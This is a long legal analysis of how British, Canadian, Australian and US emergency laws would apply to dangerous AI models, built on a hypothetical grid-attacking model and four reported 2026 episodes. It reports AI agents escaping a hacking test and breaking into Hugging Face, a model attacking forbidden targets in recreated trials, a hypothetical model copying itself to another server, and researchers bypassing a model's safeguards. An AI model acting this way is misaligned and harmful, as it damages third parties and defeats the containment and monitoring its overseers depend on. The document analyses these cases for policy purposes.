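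No statute lists the papers a minister must have. If the danger were Model A, a careful government lawyer would probably want something like this on file:

- For "it appears", a short note from officials that reports the grid test and explains why they think an attack may follow.
- For "is satisfied", a paper that goes through each legal condition in turn, attaches the test report and records what officials did to check it.
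- For "reasonable grounds", the same paper with stronger support, such as the test logs, a second tester's results and an explanation of why the contrary evidence did not change the conclusion.

In Britain the first two wordings differ less in practice than they appear to, because judges now expect a minister to have made sensible inquiries under either one, which the law did not always require. A minister who sincerely believed a rumour about Model A would probably lose in court, even though the CCA requires the minister only to be "satisfied".

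### How British judges came to look behind a minister's word

During the Second World War, Regulation 18B let the Home Secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that they had hostile associations. An earlier version had required him only to be "satisfied", and the government changed it after MPs objected. In 1940 Sir John Anderson, the Home Secretary, detained Robert Liversidge, who sued for false imprisonment and asked for the reasons for his detention.

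In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), four of the five judges in the House of Lords held that Anderson did not have to give any reasons for his belief. It was enough that he honestly believed he had reasonable cause, so the MPs' change to the wording had almost no effect. Lord Atkin dissented. He pointed out that having a broken ankle is not the same as thinking you have one, and he compared the government's reading to Humpty Dumpty's claim that words mean whatever he chooses.

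Later judges accepted his view. In 1979 Lord Diplock said in *Rossminster*, a case about a tax raid, that the wartime majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". Judges were slower to stop deferring when a government said there was an emergency. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, describes "reflexive deference" as the norm in common-law courts.

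Lord Atkin's dissent is less useful against CCA regulations than its fame suggests, because he was explaining what "reasonable cause" meant. He contrasted it with phrases such as "if satisfied", which he thought left the decision to the minister. A developer challenging a shutdown would rely more on the schools case *Tameside* (1977).

The Education Secretary could overrule a local council if he was "satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably. In May 1976 the Conservatives won control of the council in Tameside, near Manchester, and stopped most of a Labour plan to abolish the area's grammar schools, which was due to take effect that September. The Education Secretary ordered the council to go ahead with the plan, partly because he thought too little time was left to select pupils fairly.

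The House of Lords unanimously ruled against the minister. Lord Wilberforce said that the minister alone could evaluate the facts, but a court must check whether those facts existed and whether he had taken them into account. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

Under *Tameside*, a minister who wants to shut down Model A has to find out what the grid test involved. If officials did not mention that the simulated grid had no safety equipment, the minister may have been satisfied of something that nobody had properly checked. However, in a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that judges should intervene only if no reasonable minister could have thought the inquiries sufficient. A minister with six hours to act could reasonably ask fewer questions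 than one with six weeks.

#### Why a forecast need not be proved like a past event

*Rehman* (2001) is more favourable to ministers. The Home Secretary wanted to deport Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani cleric, because he believed Rehman was recruiting and raising money for an Islamist group abroad. A specialist tribunal found that the government had not proved these allegations to a high civil standard and allowed Rehman's appeal.

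The House of Lords said that the tribunal had asked the wrong question. The government should prove any past act, such as Rehman recruiting someone, on the balance of probabilities. But whether he was a danger to national security was a judgement about the future, which the Home Secretary could base on the whole picture, including suspicions that could not be proved individually. Lord Slynn added that the Home Secretary could take precautions without waiting for direct harm.

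On this approach, a minister who says that Model A copied itself to another server in October should be able to prove it. A prediction that criminals will use Model A against the grid does not need the same proof. But Lord Hoffmann said in *Rehman* that a court could still reject a conclusion that had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister could have reached.

The distinction between past facts and future risks is harder to draw for AI than for people. If Model A was tested on a simulation, the claim that it "can shut down a power grid" is partly a prediction about real grids. A developer would call the claim an unproved fact, and the government would call it an assessment of risk. The judge would probably want proof of what happened in the test but allow the minister some latitude on what it implied.

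### How a court can strike down CCA regulations

Ministers must open the regulations with a statement that names the emergency and declares they are satisfied that the conditions for making the regulations are met, that every provision is appropriate, that the regulations' effect is "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency they deal with, and that the regulations are compatible with human rights. If the file contains nothing about proportion, for example, a developer's lawyers can ask what the minister based that declaration on.

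Under the CCA as enacted, ministers must also have regard to the importance of keeping the High Court and its Scottish equivalent able to hear cases about the regulations. This duty would make interfering with the courts hard to defend, although it does not ban it outright.

Section 30 of the CCA treats emergency regulations as "subordinate legislation" for human rights purposes, even when they amend an Act, so a judge can quash them. This makes human rights claims more powerful than they were in the Belmarsh case, where the judges could not strike down the detention power itself.

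Companies have some human rights too, including a right to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) shows how a developer might use that right. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared the bank would help finance Iran's nuclear programme. Both Houses of Parliament approved the order.

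A majority of the UK Supreme Court struck it down anyway. The Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk, and it had not given the bank a chance to respond beforehand. The danger of nuclear weapons was at least as serious as most of the dangers attributed to AI, so courts can review a decision even when its subject is grave. Parliament's approval did not save the order, and a vote within the CCA's seven days would not necessarily save emergency regulations.

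Challenges to urgent public measures often fail, however. In December 2020, the Court of Appeal rejected businessman Simon Dolan's challenge to England's first Covid-19 lockdown. The government had already replaced the lockdown rules by then, but the judges still decided whether the health secretary had had the power to make them, because the public needed to know, and held that he had.

### Canada: when the grounds themselves must be reasonable

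Canada has tested the strictest of the three standards. In early 2022 people protesting Covid-19 rules blocked central Ottawa with trucks and obstructed several border crossings. On 14 February the cabinet declared a public order emergency, the first use of the Emergencies Act since Parliament passed it in 1988.

A public inquiry and the courts then reached opposite conclusions about that decision. The inquiry, which the Act requires after any use of its powers, found in early 2023 that the government had met the very high legal standard, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* (2026). In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled in *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Attorney General of Canada* (2024) and related cases that the decision was unreasonable and went beyond what the Act allowed. Three judges of the Federal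 Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling in January 2026 in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

Commissioner Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, had observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable people to disagree. The appeal judges replied that his task was to investigate the circumstances, while theirs was to decide whether the declaration was lawful. They also said that broad wording alone does not make a condition a matter of discretion.

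The judges divided the cabinet's decision into two parts. If the legal conditions are met, the cabinet has wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency, because that choice involves policy and fast-moving events. But whether the cabinet has reasonable grounds to believe the conditions are met is an objective question, on which courts should defer to the cabinet much less.

The Federal Court of Appeal relied on the history of the wording. Under the old War Measures Act, the government's proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that the crisis existed, so the courts had nothing to examine. The bill that became the Emergencies Act originally let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that there was an emergency. The government changed this to "reasonable grounds", and the minister in charge told MPs that the change would let people take the government to court. British MPs had won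 a very similar change to Regulation 18B in 1939, but in *Liversidge* the House of Lords refused to give it the effect that the Canadian judges gave theirs.

In the same case, Canada's own intelligence service had concluded that the protests did not amount to a threat to national security as the law defines it. The judges said that this conclusion did not bind the cabinet, which could use other sources, but that it deserved some weight. If AISI told a minister that Model A was not dangerous, the minister could still disagree, but would have to explain why in the file.

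The ruling may not last, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments that run into May 2027, but no hearing date. One issue in the appeal is which principles courts should apply when they review an emergency proclamation.

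According to Global News, the government argues that the lower courts should have asked whether officials acted reasonably in concluding, from what they knew at the time, that an emergency existed. It says the courts instead asked, with hindsight, whether there were reasonable grounds. The appeal judges had denied using hindsight and said that what mattered was the facts and law before the cabinet when it decided.

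The two questions could produce different answers about AI. Suppose two competent analysts disagree about whether the grid test shows a real threat. Under the government's approach, the cabinet should win if it sensibly preferred the more worried analyst. Under the stricter approach, a judge could find that preference understandable but the analyst's evidence too weak to count as reasonable grounds. If the Supreme Court accepts the government's argument, Canada's standard will move closer to Britain's "satisfied".

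### The United States: why judges attack the power and not the emergency

American courts have struck down several emergency measures, but they rarely rule that there was no emergency. One reason is that the National Emergencies Act doesn't define "emergency", so judges have no legal test to apply. Many judges also regard the existence of an emergency as a political question that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. A federal judge in Washington took that view in 2020, when environmental groups challenged President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border.

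It is usually easier to argue that the president lacks the power he has used than to argue that the danger is not real. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 because he feared a strike would cut off weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no law allowed the seizure, and it did not have to decide whether the danger was real.

The Court was less reluctant in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), where a landlord argued that the wartime housing emergency behind Washington's rent controls had ended. Justice Holmes wrote that a court need not "shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" when a law's validity depends on the facts that lawmakers declare. The case concerned an act of Congress, not a president's declaration, but it shows that American judges can examine whether an emergency exists if they choose to.

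#### What the tariff ruling decided

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court followed the pattern of the steel case. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA, the economic emergency law, to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because the power it gives a president to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

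The Court did not decide whether drugs or trade deficits were really emergencies, or whether judges can review a president's declaration at all. The government had argued that they can't. Chief Justice Roberts cited that argument as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted such a large power, since a president could use it merely by declaring an emergency. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, in which he neither accepted nor rejected the government's argument.

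The same three justices said that emergency laws are not exempt from the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear authority from Congress for a measure of vast importance. The three more liberal justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to settle the case.

The ruling leaves IEEPA's power to block transactions intact, so a president could still use it to cut off a foreign AI company. An order to shut down an American model would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the developer could argue that Congress never clearly gave the president that power, without disputing that an emergency exists.

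### Does deference make the definition irrelevant?

If judges nearly always accept that there is an emergency, the definition may hardly matter, and a determined minister could call anything an emergency. The American record gives this claim some support, as does the Belmarsh case, in which eight of nine judges accepted the government's view of the danger.

The Canadian case is the best evidence that a statutory definition of an emergency can change a court's decision. Justice Mosley wrote that he had at first leaned towards upholding the declaration, and that he might have agreed it was necessary if he had been at the cabinet table. He ruled against the government because the facts did not fit the Act's definition, though he could see why people thought that definition unsuitable for emergencies. The Federal Court of Appeal said that the government's plea for deference "could well have carried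 the day" if Parliament had not defined a public order emergency.

British judges also decide for themselves what the words of a statute mean. A minister's belief that "about to occur" means "likely within ten years" does not bind the court. Judges defer more to the decision-maker when the meaning of a phrase is settled but applying it is a matter of degree. In a 1992 case about bus companies, the House of Lords held that the phrase "a substantial part of the United Kingdom" was so imprecise that a court should overturn the regulator's view only if it was irrational.

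"Serious damage" in the CCA is probably a phrase of that kind. A judge would decide whether a "situation" can include a model that nobody has misused without deferring to the minister, because that is a question about what the word means. Deference would matter more in deciding whether a particular model threatens serious damage.

Canada's emergency lasted just over a week, and the first ruling on it came almost two years later. If courts enforce the definition of an emergency only afterwards, it may restrain the next government, but it would not bring back a model that a developer had already deleted under an emergency order. How much the definition protects a developer therefore depends on whether the developer can get to court while the order is still in force.

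### A developer goes to court

Suppose a government laboratory runs the grid test and Model A succeeds in 19 of 20 trials. The developer says the simulated grid lacked the automatic switches that protect real grids. The developer repeats the test with those switches in place, and the model succeeds in 2 of 20 trials. The minister has no evidence of a theft, an escape or a planned attack. On Monday the minister makes emergency regulations that order the data centre outside Leeds to shut Model A down and delete every copy. The developer goes to the High Court on Tuesday.

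#### The first hearing

The developer would ask the judge to suspend the order until a full hearing. The judge would compare the harm of suspending it wrongly with the harm of leaving it in place wrongly. If the government says that lives are at risk, few judges would let the developer switch the model back on after a short hearing. But deletion is permanent, and a copy kept unused in a sealed room poses little danger. The developer would therefore have a good chance of keeping its copies even if Model A had to stay off.

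Speed would matter because the regulations lapse after 30 days at most. British courts can move quickly when they have to. *Tameside* went from the minister's order to a House of Lords decision in less than two months, and in 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the suspension of Parliament within four weeks of the prime minister's advice to the Queen. If the regulations lapsed before the full hearing, the government might argue that the case no longer mattered. The developer would reply, as Dolan's lawyers could, that the public needed an answer.

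#### The grounds

The developer would probably make five arguments:

1. The regulations rest on a legal mistake, because a test result is not an event or situation that "threatens" serious damage, and no attack is "about to occur".
2. The minister did not make reasonable inquiries, as *Tameside* requires, and so never learned about the missing switches.
3. The regulations were not necessary or urgent, because the developer would have turned Model A off voluntarily if anyone had asked.
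4. Deletion was out of proportion to the danger, because an order to keep the model offline would have been enough.
5. The order violated the company's property rights, and the minister should have heard its side first.

The judge would decide the first question without deferring to the minister's view of the law, and the answer could end the case. On these facts the developer should have the stronger argument, because the minister can't point to any failure in the safeguards around Model A. But no British court has interpreted these words, and a cautious judge might decide the case on a narrower ground.

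The second would depend almost entirely on the file, because the quality of the laboratory's test matters less at this stage than whether the minister knew what was wrong with it. If officials told the minister about the second test and explained why the laboratory stood by its own, the judge would be unlikely to choose between the experts. If officials left out the second test, the regulations would be at serious risk of being struck down, even if the laboratory later turned out to be right.

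The third argument is weaker than it sounds. The CCA's last-resort condition is fairly easy to meet, and a voluntary promise isn't law. The company could also break its promise or sell the model to someone who has made no such promise. The argument would be stronger if the company had already switched off Model A and let inspectors confirm it.

The fourth ground is probably the developer's safest because the judge would not have to say that the minister was wrong about the danger. Even if Model A could black out the country, the government would have to explain why it needed to destroy every copy within a few days. If the government left a rival's equally capable model running, the developer could also cite *Bank Mellat*.

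The fifth overlaps with the fourth, but here the judge would assess proportionality directly instead of only checking the minister's reasoning. This can help a minister with poor paperwork, because a proportionate measure does not violate property rights merely because the minister justified it badly. The complaint about fairness would fail if a warning might have led someone to copy the model and hide it. But if officials had been talking to the company for weeks, the minister would struggle to explain why nobody had mentioned the plan.

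#### The evidence

In a judicial review, the judge works mostly from documents and would not normally watch a new grid test or hear experts challenge each other's methods. Under its duty of candour, the government must give the court a full and honest account of how the minister reached the decision. The developer would press for the paper the minister read, the laboratory's report and any emails in which officials expressed doubts.

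The government might also have secret intelligence about criminals who wanted to use Model A. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can examine that intelligence in a closed hearing. The developer and its own lawyers could not attend. A security-cleared "special advocate" would represent the developer's interests, and the developer might lose without knowing exactly why.

Some of the most damaging evidence could come from the developer. If its website warned that Model A could disable infrastructure, its barrister would struggle to call the minister's view irrational. The developer's case would be weaker still if it had refused to let the laboratory repeat the test with the switches installed.

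The government's timing could be just as awkward. If the laboratory finished its test in August and the minister acted in November, the judge would want to know what had made the matter urgent. Needing time to check the result would be a good answer if the file contained records of the checks.

#### The likely result

On these facts the developer would probably win at least part of its case. The order to delete every copy is the most vulnerable, because the government could have kept the model offline with milder measures. The rest would depend on whether the judge accepted that an unused model can be a threatening situation. A ruling against the regulations might not take effect at once, because English judges have been able to delay a quashing order since 2022. A delay would give ministers time to ask Parliament for a proper power.

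The outcome could be different if inspectors had found on the Sunday that an outsider had broken into the server. The minister could then point to a failed safeguard and a reason to hurry, and would have much less need to rely on the disputed test. The developer could still object to the deletion of its copies, but would find it much harder to argue that there was no emergency.

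## The definitions applied to four AI episodes of 2026

Between June and September 2026, governments had four real cases to consider instead of the imaginary Model A. OpenAI found a dangerous ability in one of its own models. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. People at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. The US government cut off two Anthropic models before anyone had shown that the models had caused harm.

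None of the four episodes would clearly have met the trigger for an emergency in Britain, Canada or Australia, though the reasons differ. In the United States, the president could have declared an emergency over any of them, but would have had few powers to use against an American company. These conclusions are analysis rather than settled law, because no court or government appears to have tested the episodes against an emergency statute.

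Each test assumes that the decision-maker is in the country concerned and knows only what people knew at the time. The American results use IEEPA, the economic emergency law, because the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency and the Stafford and PREP Acts give no power to stop an activity.

### OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

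Without waiting for a government to act, the company paused any work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The company restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work.

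Under the CCA, the kind of harm is the easiest part to establish, because an attack on hospitals or the electricity supply could cause several of the listed harms. By September a minister could also have been satisfied about Astra's abilities, since OpenAI had published results and delayed its own product because of those results. The August announcement was weaker evidence. Being unable to rule out a danger may show that the model "may cause" harm, but the CCA also requires a situation that "threatens" serious damage.

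Under the narrower version of the "situation" argument, whether Astra counts as an emergency depends on its safeguards. OpenAI said they were good enough for release. When it tested attempts to get round the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded at this stage, but the company had other safeguards, including software that watches for misuse. Astra therefore looks more like a contained hazard, such as a well-run chemical plant, than an exposed one, such as a vial of smallpox on a bus. A minister who disagreed would need evidence that the other safeguards did not work.

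#### Did OpenAI's own restrictions remove the urgency?

For a few weeks, a government order was probably not urgent, because the company had already stopped the work that the order would have halted. On 10 August, a minister would have struggled to explain to Parliament why an order could not wait.

But OpenAI's restrictions were voluntary, so the urgency could return whenever the company chose to lift them. OpenAI also wrote the framework that defines "Critical" and used it to decide that its own safeguards were adequate. The best time to argue for emergency regulations was between 1 and 3 September, after OpenAI had confirmed the danger and before it released the model.

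Even then, the release was easier to reverse than the publication of a model's weights. Customers use Astra through OpenAI's service, so the company could withdraw it, as Anthropic had withdrawn its models in June. A withdrawal after release could still prevent an attack, though it would not undo one that had already happened.

The restrictions also make the finding more believable, because companies don't usually spend heavily on a danger they think is imaginary. OpenAI says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring its models takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The restrictions therefore strengthen the minister's evidence of danger, even as they weaken the case for an order. This seems reasonable, because it gives developers an incentive to act early.

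OpenAI warns that a model this good at hacking could cause harm through its own unauthorised actions, even during development, and limits on customers do not address that danger. The company relies on isolated computers and monitoring to prevent such harm. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is very quick by the standards of emergency law, but a fast-moving model could do a lot in that time.

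#### The other countries

Astra's ability falls most clearly outside Canada's definition, because it was not an accident, a disease or a natural event, and nobody was known to be planning sabotage with it. Australia's Prime Minister would have had to be satisfied that an emergency was likely, but OpenAI's finding contained no estimate of how likely an attack was.

The US president could not easily have used IEEPA against the model, because its source was American. He could have used the statute against foreign hackers who obtained the model. He might not have needed a new declaration to do so, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyber attacks in April 2015 and Presidents Trump and Biden renewed it.

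### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a very difficult hacking test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

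Emergency statutes define an emergency by the damage, not by the number of attackers or the novelty of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and data, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

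Perez reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. The company then paused some of its training and let investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

The break-in was an "event" and had already occurred, so it meets the CCA's first and third requirements. It does not meet the harm requirement, because nobody in Britain is known to have died, lost power or gone without medical care as a result. Data theft is not one of the harms the CCA lists, so it counts only if it leads to one of them.

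The argument for an emergency was strongest before anyone knew who was responsible. On 17 July, a minister would have known that an autonomous AI system of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face, whose files many other businesses download and build on. No government could order an unknown owner to switch the system off, and if it had altered those files, the damage could have spread widely. But Hugging Face had said the day before that its public files appeared clean, so serious damage in Britain was still a guess.

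#### Whether a contained incident shows a continuing danger

After the agents stopped, the legal position depended on how much of the cause was left. A cook who puts out a pan fire has ended the emergency. But if faulty wiring throughout the building caused the fire, the neighbours are still in danger, and the fire is good evidence of that danger.

Some of the danger had passed, because OpenAI had ended the test, switched off one of the models and tightened its security. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, was still in use. When OpenAI recreated conditions like those of the July test, without the safeguards in customers' versions, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of trials. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the July incident. If so, Sol still had the tendency to attack, but customers' versions had safeguards against it. Those safeguards had not failed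 in July, because the test ran with reduced safeguards.

Conditions at other companies may have posed a greater danger. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would not escape from tests, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. In the same month, AISI found that models from two companies had acted against outsiders during its own tests. A lawyer could fairly describe this as a continuing situation in which companies test powerful agents inside barriers that may not hold, and cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence of it.

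Besides establishing an emergency, ministers would have to show that the situation threatens serious damage. The July escape did limited harm to one company, so they would have to show that the next one could be much worse. They could point out that models are becoming better at hacking. A developer could reply that Astra, the more capable model, did not attack any forbidden target in OpenAI's recreated test. AISI's results were less reassuring, however. If weak testing is an industry-wide problem that will last for years, ministers would also struggle to explain why Parliament could not pass a law on how companies must test their agents.

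The incident fits Canada's law better than the other three episodes do, but only partly. The agents' escape could count as an "accident", and it was over quickly enough to be "temporary". But it did not seriously endanger Canadians, and the companies dealt with it without special powers. Australia's wording covers an emergency that "has recently occurred", but the harm was not nationally significant there.

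IEEPA requires a threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States, and the source here turned out to be American. For four days, though, a president might reasonably have suspected a foreign attacker and could have declared an emergency on that mistaken belief. Once OpenAI came forward, he would have had to look for another power.

### The September warnings

In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that companies racing towards superintelligence were "gambling with our lives". LBC reported him as saying that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him on 9 September, put the risk at more than 10% within ten years, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe.

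Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Perez, the essay proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers coordinate checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

Coxon's warning, like the letter from the head of Model A's company, is evidence of a danger, not the danger itself. The danger he described would have been just as great if he had resigned without saying anything.

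A warning can occasionally cause damage itself. In September 2021, reports that BP might close some petrol stations for lack of lorry drivers set off panic buying, and many British stations ran out of fuel. If a warning about AI made enough people empty their bank accounts, the resulting cash shortage could be an emergency, because the CCA lists disruption to the supply of money. Ministers would then have powers to deal with the shortage, but they could not use the panic as a reason to close an AI laboratory.

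None of the three statements identifies a particular system, a failed safeguard or a month in which something will go wrong, which weakens them as evidence. Amodei's proposal also suggests he thought there was some time left, because companies and governments would need months to agree on checkpoints. A minister might ask why Anthropic did not stop training its models if the danger was immediate. Anthropic could sensibly answer that its rivals would carry on, but that is also an argument for a law that applies to everyone.

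The British government took the warning seriously without treating it as an emergency. LBC reported that the prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security" and had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. Under the Australian definition, a 10% chance over ten years would not make an emergency "likely" in any ordinary sense of that word. In Canada, the cabinet would have no accident, outbreak or act of sabotage to name.

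#### When the speaker is a politician

On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that "in my view AI is a national emergency". The statement had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence through ordinary legislation.

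A president who had used the same words in a formal proclamation would still have needed a legal power to act. Sanders said that many millions of jobs could be lost, but a president could not easily use IEEPA against that threat if its source was American.

In reply, the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* warned that talk of an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency, such as a widespread cyber attack, came later. A false alarm would not legally prevent a later president from declaring another emergency, but it might weaken public trust and make people slower to cooperate.

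### The US order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model and gave no specific details of the danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

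In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their method led the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected that the order was out of proportion to the finding. It said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It argued that if such a narrow gap justified recalling a model, no leading company could release a new one. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned by the next day. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely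 strong.

This account comes mostly from the company. The government has not published the order, and Perez notes that its legal basis is unstated. Officials may have had evidence they did not share.

On the public facts, Fable is the episode closest in form to the narrower "situation" argument. It was a powerful model in public use, and somebody had shown that one of its safeguards could fail. But the failure seems to have exposed very little. If weaker models could do the same things, fixing the safeguard would have made hardly anyone safer.

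A minister could reply that a minor weakness may become a serious one. Anthropic had said that somebody would probably find a way round most of the safeguards eventually. That is a fair reason for vigilance, but it applies to every model on the market, so treating it as an emergency would raise the problem of the chemical plants again.

The evidence would also have been hard to defend in a British court. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the problem. Under *Tameside*, a judge would ask whether anyone had considered the obvious question of what other models could do. A minister who learned of the report on Friday afternoon could be excused for not knowing the answer that evening, but would find it harder to justify an order still in force two weeks later.

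#### What the use of ordinary law implies

Export-control rules are ordinary law, and they worked very quickly here. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. It is hard to argue that existing law is too slow when it can remove a product worldwide in an evening. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials did not need an order. Under the CCA, and still more under Canada's stricter test, such facts would count heavily against emergency powers.

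But the order stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company that checked passports could have kept serving American customers. Export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to stopping a domestic criminal or a model that is escaping its developer's control. One successful use doesn't show that they would work against either.

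British ministers would have a better argument that emergency regulations were a last resort, because Britain's export rules do little to control the use of British technology at home. If the model were American and the US government had already cut off access to it, British regulations would be unnecessary.

The American laws in question have no last-resort condition, so using export controls doesn't affect whether the president could also have declared an emergency. When Congress let its main export-control statute lapse in 2001, presidents used IEEPA, an emergency law, to keep the controls in force until a new statute passed in 2018. During those years, an order like the one in June would have been an emergency measure.

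Under IEEPA, Anthropic could also have argued that a model's written answers are "information or informational materials", whose flow the law does not let a president restrict. In 2020, judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

For people outside the United States, the shutdown itself could have counted as the event. If British hospitals had depended on Fable to run their wards, its sudden loss might have disrupted health services, which is one of the harms on the CCA's list. Nobody could have depended on it that much three days after its release, but a similar order in a few years might cause such disruption.

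### The results

This table is analysis, not a record of legal findings. It applies the definitions to each episode as it stood at a particular time: Astra on 2 September, Hugging Face on 21 July (when OpenAI disclosed its part), the warnings in mid-September, and the Anthropic models on the evening of 12 June, after the company had switched them off. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could argue either side. "None" means the law has no such condition. The last-resort column also covers urgency where the law requires it.

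| Episode and law | Event or situation | Harm | Time | Last resort | Belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: UK | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Astra: Canada | No | Yes | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Astra: Australia | Arguable | Yes | No estimate of likelihood | None | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Astra: US (IEEPA) | Foreign users only | Yes | Threat is enough | None | President decides | Against foreign users only |
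| Hugging Face: UK | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face: Canada | Yes, as an accident | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face: Australia | Yes | No | Yes | None | No | No |
| Hugging Face: US (IEEPA) | No, American source | Doubtful | Threat is enough | None | President decides | No |
| Warnings: UK | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Warnings: Canada | No | Yes | No | Arguable | No | No |
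| Warnings: Australia | No | Yes | No | None | No | No |
| Warnings: US (IEEPA) | No, American source | Yes | Threat is enough | None | President decides | No |
| Anthropic models: UK | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable | No | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Anthropic models: Canada | No | Doubtful | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic models: Australia | Arguable | Doubtful | No | None | Doubtful | Probably not |
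| Anthropic models: US (IEEPA) | Foreign users only | Arguable | Threat is enough | None | President decides | Arguable, against foreign users |

The Hugging Face incident certainly happened but did little damage, while the warnings describe enormous damage that nobody can connect to an event. Astra is the most useful starting point for testing the definitions on other facts, because the feared harm was serious and the model existed.

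### Changing one fact at a time

The answers below are also analysis. They assume that one fact about Astra was different on 2 September and everything else was the same.

| Changed fact | UK | Canada | Australia | US (IEEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory confirms Astra's abilities | Still doubtful | No | Probably not | No change |
| A copy is outside OpenAI's control | Probably yes | Depends on how it got out | Yes, if serious harm is likely | Yes, if foreigners hold it |
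| Police find a plan to attack a named target | Probably, unless police can stop it | Depends on the motive | Yes, if the plan is credible | Yes, if the attackers are foreign |
| OpenAI sets a date to publish the weights | Probably yes | No | Arguable | No change |

#### Independent confirmation

Confirming Astra's abilities would strengthen the minister's evidence and resolve the Cato Institute's objection to relying on a laboratory's internal warning. But it would not change any of the four answers, because those abilities were not the main point in dispute. A test of the safeguards would be more useful. If AISI reported that ordinary criminals could get round them in an afternoon, the British answer might well change from doubtful to probable.

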